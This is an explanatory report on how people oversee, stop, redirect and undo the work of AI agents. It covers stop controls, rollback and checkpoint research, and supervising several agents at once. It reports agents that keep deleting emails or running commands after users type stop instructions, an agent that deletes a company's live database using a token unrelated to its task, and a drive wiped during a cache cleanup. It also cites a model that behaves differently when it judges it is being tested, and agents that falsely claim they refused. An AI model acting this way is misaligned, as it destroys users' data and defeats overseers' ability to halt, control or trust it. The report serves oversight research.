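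Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator then tried to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the translations and in under 3% with other tools, so the translations helped, but it still failed most of the time.

The translations can also be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. Researchers can check an invented quotation against the original text, but they have nothing similar to check an invented motive against. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly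 reward faithful explanations. They therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across many translations instead of relying on a single sentence.

Even a correct reading of a model's internal activity may not show how the model will behave in real use. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read internal activity to audit Claude Mythos 5.2, and found that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, it is hard to know how far good behaviour in a test, including honest reporting, will carry over to a user's real work.

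The translator described in May is also impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Anthropic said then that it was working to make the method more reliable and reduce the computation it needs. Lindsey considers better tools for reading activations more urgent now that models put less of their reasoning into words.

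## Stopping, redirecting and taking over

A user may see that an agent is making a mistake and still be unable to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an executive at Meta, could see on her phone which commands an agent was running and had several minutes to halt it, but nothing she typed stopped it.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Yue had installed on a Mac mini and controlled through a chat app. She had asked it to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. Instead, it started clearing out old emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent went on running commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it, according to The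 Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Her instruction to wait had already failed. Yue blamed *compaction*, in which the program shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model, usually by summarising the older parts. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't really contradict her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and the agent could have got it from there.

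The stop messages probably failed for a different reason. According to *Streaming and queue mode*, an unofficial guide from around that time, OpenClaw's default setting held new messages until the agent finished its current turn. If Yue had that setting, the model would not have received "STOP OPENCLAW" until the turn was over. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that the program itself treats as a stop command.

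Three of Yue's four messages are now in *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, OpenClaw's current list of phrases that stop a run. A phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so the program would still treat it as an ordinary message for the model.

### Where a stop command goes

The program around the model has to carry out a stop, and a command can fall short at several points:

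1. **The program receives the command.** A stop button has only one meaning, but the program has to recognise a typed message as a command. Otherwise the message goes to the model as text.
2. **The program finds a point at which it can act.** In OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, an ordinary message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the model has requested several calls in order, OpenClaw can skip the later ones once the first has started. If the model has requested them all at once, they all run before it reads the message. A recognised stop command takes a separate route and doesn't wait for the model's decision.
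3. **Running processes end or continue.** The agent may have started a script or a server that works in the background, and ending the agent's turn may leave it running.
4. **The program deals with waiting messages.** OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that a stop for the whole session cancels these first, so that none of them can start new work while the old run shuts down. Claude Code does the opposite when the user presses Esc. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, it interrupts the turn and then sends the waiting messages right away. Someone who had queued "then email the colleague" and pressed Esc to halt everything would start the agent on the email.
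5. **Subordinate agents stop or carry on.** An agent may have passed parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic provides a separate key command to kill those working in the background, and the user has to press it twice within three seconds.
6. **Finished actions stay in place.** If the user stops the Lisbon agent after it has changed the flight but before it has changed the hotel, they will arrive on Tuesday with a room that starts on Wednesday.

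The differences between products matter most when something is still running.

| Product | A message typed during the work | The usual stop control | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Normally reaches the model after the running tool call | A stop phrase or the /stop command | Background processes, until someone ends them separately |
| Claude Code | Reaches the model when the current tool calls finish | Esc | Background agents, and work on messages the user had queued |
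| Codex | Reaches the model at its next decision | Esc or Ctrl+C | Background terminals, until the user types /stop |
| GitHub's Copilot in the terminal | Waits in a queue | Ctrl+C | A file write already in progress |

The /stop command ends the agent's run in OpenClaw, but in Codex it ends the background programs left running after an interruption, according to the code change *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*. Leaving these programs running can make sense, since a programmer who interrupts to correct a small mistake may not want to restart a test server. But someone trying to stop a bad script needs to know to use /stop after interrupting the agent.

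GitHub says that pressing Ctrl+C in Copilot removes one queued prompt and cancels the current work only when the queue is empty. A user with three prompts waiting has to press it four times to stop the agent, which keeps working during the first three presses.

### Why a typed "stop" is weaker

A message asking the model to stop works only if it arrives in time and the model acts on it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane recounts a December 2025 case in which a user of the coding agent Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

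An agent's acknowledgement of a halt is poor evidence that it has stopped. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents obey a halt, and scores acknowledging it separately from stopping. In the test, the agent checks a server by running several commands, and the halt arrives after the first or second. The agent counts as stopped only if it issues no further commands, whatever its final message says about the halt.

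Even a message that reaches the agent quickly may not stop an action already under way. In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter sends waiting messages immediately, but a shell command that is already running moves to the background and continues. If the command is deleting files, it can keep deleting them while the model processes the message "stop deleting files".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends building shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. The operating system's control was the one that worked for Yue. The program can also offer a less drastic option, such as OpenClaw's "Send now" link, which interrupts the running tools without ending the run. The link appears only for tools that can stop safely, and OpenClaw tells the user when a message has to wait.

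### Pausing, redirecting and taking over

Stopping is too blunt for many problems. Users have three other ways to intervene:

- A **pause** prevents new actions but keeps the agent's plan and progress, so the work can continue later.
- With **redirection**, the agent carries on under a changed instruction, such as "keep the hotel fee under €40".
- In a **takeover**, the user does part of the task by hand and then returns it to the agent. For example, the user might phone the hotel to negotiate the fee.

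Stopping, redirecting or taking over from an agent requires a decision about the action in progress. In their review of 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step. Finishing may be safer for a payment, because a user who interrupts it halfway may not know whether the money has been sent. Similarly, Copilot finishes writing a file before stopping, to avoid leaving it damaged.

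After a takeover, the agent also needs to check what the user changed. If the user has moved the hotel booking by phone, an agent that relies on its earlier notes might try to move it again.

When several people share an OpenClaw agent, by default another admitted participant in the same conversation can redirect a run. The agent keeps the permissions of the person who started the run, so a colleague could influence actions that they have no permission to take themselves. Administrators can turn this off.

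### How well agents absorb a change

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested redirection on 165 web tasks involving a forum, a shopping site, a map, a code-sharing site and a shop's management pages. They split each request into an opening instruction and a later message that together meant the same as the original. The later message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. It normally arrived once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had in a run with only the opening instruction.

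The researchers compared these runs with runs in which the agent never received the later message. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks each model solved when the message added a requirement.

| Model | Solved without the message | Solved with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
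| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

Interrupting an agent rarely made it fail a task it would otherwise have solved. When agents adapted, most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the message. But the best model still failed on 45% of the tasks.

In one failure on the map site, the user asked for the difference between walking and driving times to a university, then specified Randyland as the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so it compared times for the wrong journey. Its reply could easily have reassured a user who wasn't watching the map. A successful agent edited the form and recalculated the route before answering.

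Zou and colleagues also tried up to three interruptions, each containing information the task needed. Opus solved 5% of tasks with no interruptions and 42% with all three. DeepSeek improved with the first two but fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third.

The test probably overstates the difficulty of handling interruptions in some ways and understates it in others. It does not compare these results with runs in which the agent had the full request from the start, so some of the failures may reflect weak web browsing. It also omits a harder kind of interruption, because the later messages never made finished work invalid, as would happen if a user changed their mind after the agent had paid for a flight. The models tested are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

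Products have made corrections easier to deliver. Replit's agent now receives follow-up messages during its current work by default, though users can queue them for later, according to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. In OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), users with a supported connection can correct GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response. Faster delivery gives the agent less time to do the wrong thing, but the agent still has to act on the correction as well as acknowledge it.

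### A deletion in nine seconds

In April 2026 Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, had no realistic chance to interrupt an AI agent before it deleted the company's live database. PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses, was running Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the database at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

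By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. The agent made it in a single request, and Railway's system carried out such requests immediately, without confirmation. A stop button would have prevented the deletion only if someone had been watching, recognised that one line of code would delete live data, and pressed the button before the agent sent the request.

Limiting the agent's access could have helped. The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that such tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious.

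Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions requested this way take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. The delay applies even if the agent ignores an instruction, and people no longer have to react within seconds. Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message.

While developing their categories, Wang and colleagues separated incidents in which users had no timely chance to intervene from those in which an intervention or handoff failed, because users could have done different things in each. A better stop button might have saved many of Yue's emails but would have helped PocketOS very little.

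### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use, drawing on millions of interactions from two sources. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but almost all of that work was software engineering. The company's public interface, through which other businesses build agents, covered a wider range of work, but there they could study only individual tool calls, of which they sampled 998,481.

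To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude judge things such as why someone had interrupted and how complex a task was, instead of reading the underlying data themselves. They checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

The researchers measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

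Experienced users gave Claude more freedom and interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

Claude also stopped by itself to consult the user. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic grouped the common reasons on both sides, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

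| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
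| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In about one in seven interruptions, the user wanted to continue alone or do the next step by hand, so some interruptions count as takeovers. Only 5% of interruptions came from users who had changed what they wanted, which is the situation Zou and colleagues simulated. Users interrupted far more often to supply missing context or a correction.

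Claude's stops to ask questions usefully add to human oversight, but their frequency does not show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as plan mode may have affected the counts.

On the public interface, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

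### Whether experienced users are watching

Anthropic interprets the two trends in Claude Code as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and people who interrupt one turn in eleven are clearly still paying some attention, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

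The product's settings could explain part of the change. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users could object to an action by refusing it at the prompt. Once they turned the prompts off, they had to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if people didn't object to more actions. Some people may also have turned the prompts off because they were tired of approving actions.

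Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more help from a person. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote.

Longer turns could have the same effect. Suppose a user has the same small chance of interrupting after every action. If they interrupt 5% of turns that last 10 actions, they would interrupt about 9% of turns that last 18 actions, without being any more attentive.

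The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These people may have supervised agents differently from the start, so the rising curves don't necessarily show individuals changing their habits.

Between August and December, the average number of human interventions in Claude Code sessions run by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models may simply have needed less correction. A rise in interruptions among other users is therefore not by itself a good sign.

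The share of harmful actions that users caught is unknown. An uninterrupted turn might contain good work that the user checked, or a mistake that nobody noticed. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare interruptions with the agent's mistakes, ideally by following the same users over time and comparing tasks of similar difficulty. Auto mode has also become the usual default since the study, so new users may no longer start by checking every action.

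### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

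The words "safe state" matter for agents. Halting the Lisbon agent between the flight and the hotel would be prompt, but it would not leave the trip in a safe state. To meet a similar requirement for trips, a designer might have the agent finish or cancel linked bookings together, or at least tell the user which bookings no longer match.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that sorts a personal inbox or edits a company's code would not normally count as high-risk. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

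Feng and colleagues proposed a different approach in December 2025, which is to regulate the interface itself. They compare it to laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The proposal covers six features:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interruption and takeover
- a mode that requires direct supervision on sensitive sites
- rules that users can write for the agent
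- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display of whether the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still working

Feng and colleagues argue that a rule about what users can see and do also forces companies to change how their agents work. For example, a company can't honestly offer a takeover button unless its agent can hand over control. They accept that many companies already have reasons to provide these features, but worry that companies might remove them for convenience or under market pressure. They would first require the features that companies have the least incentive to add, such as the sandbox display.

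Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of interaction, and that making people approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would have to comply with any such rules, but the poor record of approval prompts supports its point.

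That argument applies more to mandatory prompts than to a working stop control. Feng and colleagues also want outside evaluators to check that required features behave as expected, which would be more informative than checking that a stop button exists. An evaluator could press the button while an agent had a command running, a message waiting and a second agent in the background, then record what was still running a minute later.

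## Undoing what the agent has done

After stopping an agent, the user still has to deal with the changes it has already made. The undo command, which people used to ordinary software will look for, depends on conditions that an agent's work often doesn't meet.

### Undo in one program

A word processor keeps a list of recent actions, called a stack, with instructions for reversing each one. If someone types a sentence, makes a heading bold and deletes a paragraph, the program stores three reversals. The last one includes the paragraph's text, which the program needs to restore it. Pressing Ctrl+Z runs the newest reversal and takes it off the stack. The program works backwards because a later action may depend on an earlier one.

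*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. The full earlier state must be on record, the person or agent must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A word processor editing a private document meets all three conditions, but an agent that changes files, moves a hotel booking and emails a colleague does not. No single program records all of the agent's actions, the hotel decides whether to accept a reversal, and the colleague may already have read the email.

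Software can rewind an agent's memory much more easily than it can undo the agent's actions. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), it can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. A button that returns a chat to an earlier message may therefore leave every database change in place.

### A cleared cache and an empty drive

In late 2025 a developer asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files, and the agent erased the developer's entire D: drive. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the agent reviewed its logs and blamed the deletion on misreading a file path, which had pointed a delete command at the whole drive. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the agent had been running in "Turbo mode"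 and afterwards suggested recovery software. Wang and colleagues report that attempts to recover the files largely failed.

When someone deletes a folder in the Windows file browser, it normally goes to the recycle bin, where the files stay until someone empties it. The agent used a terminal command, rmdir, which skips the bin and so removed the easiest way to recover the files. Windows then treats the space as free, and new data can overwrite the old files. The command's "/q" option only turned off the confirmation question, which was the last chance to refuse the deletion, although the AI Incident Database account attributes the bypass of the bin to it.

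A post on Cursor's user forum, *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, describes the same command deleting about 80 GB. These are individual users' accounts, but the weakness is real, because files an agent deletes by typing commands don't go to the recycle bin, as they do when a person deletes them by clicking. Davidov's family photographs also bypassed the Trash and could be recovered only from an iCloud backup.

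Designers can build tools that save whatever is needed to undo an action. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool has a part that does this just before the action runs. For example, before deleting a database, the tool copies its structure and contents. A file deletion tool could similarly move files to the recycle bin.

### An early proposal

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people could often check an agent's results afterwards instead of approving its actions in advance, because they can judge a result better than a proposed action. This makes sense only if users can reverse a bad result or know how bad it could be. GoEX therefore combined an undo feature with limits on the agent's access.

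GoEX looks up a known reversal for each action. If none exists, it has the language model write one, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accepted that this does not guarantee a correct reversal and that the model might get each new reversal wrong once. That may be tolerable for a Slack message, but one wrong reversal could ruin a payroll database. For databases, GoEX can instead keep all changes provisional until the user accepts them. The database can then guarantee a return to its earlier state, although other users may have to wait.

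GoEX could also save a copy of an email before the agent deleted it. It could not recall a sent email, so the only protection was to withhold permission to send. The proposal was a design with a prototype, and later work measured agent rollback.

### Ten files, a database and two emails

Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to raise prices by 3%, and the agent raises them by 30%. It edits ten price lists, changes 400 prices in a database and emails the new prices to two customers. An employee notices an hour later. By then, a colleague has corrected a phone number in one of the price lists, and a customer has ordered and paid at the wrong price.

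| Method | What it saves | What it recovers | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checkpoint or version control | The ten price lists from before the run | All ten lists, though a full restore also erases the phone number correction | The database and the emails |
| Saved database values | The 400 old prices | The old prices | The customer's order and the emails |
| Work on a copy | The original files and database, which the agent never touches | Everything in them, if someone finds the error before accepting the copy | Emails, unless the software holds those too |
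| Dry run | A list of proposed changes | Nothing needs recovery if someone spots the 30% | Effects the preview did not predict |
| Delayed sending | Two unsent emails | Both, if someone finds the error before they go out | Everything after they go out |
| Compensation | Order number, amount paid and recipients | The overpayment, through a refund | What the customers have read, and anything they did because of it |

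A common problem with undoing an agent's edit is that it can also erase changes made afterward. Waghmare and Sufi tested rollback on small text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved version erased the later edit every time. A merge, which compares the original with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

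Working on a copy avoids most of this repair. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a copy with an outbox that holds outgoing actions until the software has checked the whole task. The wholesaler's employee could then review the price lists, the database and both draft emails before any of them took effect. A dry run takes less work because it only predicts what would happen. Some cloud services already offer dry runs, and Patil and colleagues want others to do so too, so that users can approve the predicted result.

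Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that the software has to find a suitable counter-action for each tool call, along with the details that counter-action needs, such as an order number. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the counter-action requires its own permissions and can fail. For example, an agent that can take payments may not be allowed to issue refunds.

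If the wholesaler had file checkpoints and saved database values but no outbox, a sensible order of repair would be:

1. **Stop the agent** and cancel any work still waiting.
2. **Save the current state**, including the phone number correction and the new order, in case the repair goes wrong.
3. **Email both customers** and ask them to disregard the new prices, since they could place an order at any moment.
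4. **Restore the database prices**, but only where the agent's value is still there. Waghmare and Sufi found that this condition protected later changes to the same row.
5. **Merge the old price lists** with the colleague's correction.
6. **Correct the order, refund the difference** and send both customers the right prices.

Undoing the steps strictly in reverse would also start with the emails, since the agent sent them last, but the final correction to them can't go out until the prices are right. The order and its price need to be repaired together. *Mnemosyne* (2026) enforces this by rejecting any compensation that would leave an active record depending on a cancelled one.

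Even after all six steps, two customers have read the wrong prices. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that previews what a rollback will restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically offset. This is better than a plain "Undo" button, which would suggest that the emails had been withdrawn.

### Holding an email or apologising for it

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured how much delayed sending helps. They ran 500 trials in which a job failed, timed out or ended for another reason, so its email should never have gone out.

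| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Hold the email until the whole job succeeds | 0 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Send the email and compensate afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Compensation predictably did poorly, since an email can't be unsent. The checkpoint result is more useful, because returning to an earlier point made the agent repeat some calls and send the email again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar failures in other agent software, including a payment made twice.

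Holding back every action would make many tasks impossible. In Atomix's travel example, the agent books the flight, hotel and car immediately because it needs real confirmations, and only the confirmation email waits. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email, but the hotel may still charge a cancellation fee. When Atomix holds several emails, it has to release them one at a time. If the second fails after the first has been sent, Atomix can only record that the job is half finished.

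The software in these trials detected that the job had failed. But the wholesaler's agent would have completed its job without a failure, only at the wrong price, so Atomix would have released both emails unless a person or a separate check had caught the 30% figure first.

### What rollback costs and how often it helps

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rolls back files, running programs and a remote database together. It saves the local state between tool calls, copying only what has changed. For each database change, it records the old values and the operation that would undo the change, and it refuses any request it cannot reverse. To roll back, it undoes the database changes from newest to oldest, restores the files and then restarts the programs.

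This added 1% to completion time on system administration tasks and about 3% on software configuration and database tasks. Full copies added 20% on system administration tasks and 59% on software configuration tasks. Such small delays are a weak reason for leaving out checkpoints. But the prototype can reverse remote changes only in databases that use SQL, the standard database language, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. The wholesaler's database would break that assumption as soon as a customer placed an order.

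*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rollback helps agents finish their work, using a system that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only continue and 87.8% when it could rewind. In a separate test, the agent got another chance at 50 failed runs and rescued 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

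One task shows why restoring an earlier state can work better than trying to repair the damage. An agent had to catalogue some image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it was supposed to leave unchanged. It used a wrong setting and overwrote all six. Without rewinding, it made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals and the task failed. When it rewound instead, it recovered the originals, kept its earlier repairs to the program and finished the task.

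These success rates do not measure how often a user could undo an agent's mistake. The agent learned from automated checks which requirement it had failed, whereas the wholesaler had to notice the wrong prices unaided. AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it would recover the ten price lists and nothing else.

Network problems can also disrupt reversals. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. Two small models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Simple retries duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Two newer commercial models did worse with simple retries, recovering in about 21% of cases.

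The best remedy was for every service to recognise and ignore repeated requests. With this in place, the newer models recovered 97.2% of the time. Despite the benchmark's name, agents in it are never asked to undo anything, and Sah and colleagues have not yet tested faults during a reversal. But a refund is also a remote request, so an agent that misses the confirmation could plausibly refund the customer twice.

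### "Act freely if reversible, ask if not"

This rule is attractive because it saves the user's attention for lasting mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi turn it into five classes, shown here with examples from ordinary work.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Searching for flights | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
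| Compensable | Booking a hotel with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget the user has approved |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer | Never act without explicit permission |

The rule depends on someone classifying each action correctly, and people may disagree. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with help from AI. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and the new labels matched the originals in only 75 of 148 cases. In 67 of the other 73, the reviewer judged the action harder to undo than the original label indicated. This was not an independent test of accuracy, but it shows that the labels depend heavily on how the classes are defined. The same caution applies to Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible.

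Even closing a browser tab can't always be fully undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting.

A wrong label can make an otherwise good system fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email in their tests, 300 of the 500 wrong messages were sent. Asking the acting agent for the label seems especially unwise, because *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. *POLAR* (2026) instead searches for actions that would reverse the proposed ones, then blocks the request or estimates the total loss.

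That total matters because steps that are harmless alone can do damage together. Cancelling one hotel booking might cost €15, but cancelling ten would cost €150. An agent can safely delete either a file or its backup, but not both. In the PocketOS incident, a single request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

Reading data can also have effects that cannot be undone. An agent that has read a private file can leak its contents by putting them in the address of a web page it opens. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval for every change would have prompted the user in 18 of these runs, and also requiring it for web requests made after the agent had read data would have prompted the user in all 29.

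The rule did not reduce the number of prompts. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have prompted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times if the agent had asked before every change. The recorded runs came from one older model doing tasks such as customer service, where many changes are hard to reverse. A programmer working in a folder with good checkpoints might see a much larger benefit.

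The ability to undo an agent's actions can also expire. CoAgent deletes its saved data once the agent's session is final, so it may be too late to undo an error found the next day. Other people's work can also interfere with undoing a change. Waghmare and Sufi used a standard command in the version control program Git to undo an agent's latest change after a colleague had added another. The command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

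In one incident Wang and colleagues describe, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place when its user asked. Using a tool that adds people to the list would probably put this person at the back, even though it looks like the exact reverse of removing them. Reversibility is therefore a safe reason for an agent to act without asking only when the software has saved what it needs to undo the action, the agent cannot delete the saved copy, and nobody else is relying on the current state.

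## Dividing attention among long runs and several agents

Reading a plan, answering a question and correcting a wrong price all take the user's time, and a user with five agents has to divide the same amount of time among them. A single long run causes a similar problem, because the user turns to other work and, on returning, has to remember what they asked for and find out what has happened since.

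By August 2026, agents' hours in interactive sessions at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by six to one, according to the company's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

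Departments vary widely around this average, as *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) shows with figures from one of the study's charts. Reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so an engineer's agents write more than six million words a week. Most of that text probably doesn't need to be read, but someone still has to find the parts that do.

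Agents also wait for people, and *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this waiting made up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This isn't necessarily a waste. As Hochstein notes, the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an agent with an unimportant question can wait until tomorrow.

It is hard to tell which agent can wait. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who announce "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as a child with a bleeding finger.

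Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", the study's term for managing agents, which rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions. Some have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and some have one agent review another's output.

### How many agents one person can manage

Robotics researchers worked on the same question in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define as follows:

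- **Neglect time** is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
- **Interaction time** is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance.

The formula is **fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**. Neglect time divided by interaction time is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone, and adding 1 includes the first robot.

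Suppose each of a user's agents works well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While one agent works, the user has time to attend to 20 ÷ 4 = 5 others, which makes six in all. Olsen and Goodrich's method gives the same answer. Each agent takes up 4 minutes of every 24, or a sixth of the user's time, so six agents take up all of it and leave no time for the user's own work or for breaks.

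Crandall and colleagues present the result as an upper bound for robots that are alike and independent of each other, but agents often differ and depend on one another. For a mixed team, the researchers check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. If the Lisbon agent needs an answer within 10 minutes because a fare is about to expire, and four other agents each need 4 minutes of the user's time, the user could be busy for 16 minutes and miss the fare. The team is too large even if the other four could wait all day.

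The assumption that agents are independent also fails when they share work. In the five-day itinerary example, the budget agent cancelled a hotel that the calendar agent was still planning around, so the user had to understand both agents to correct either one.

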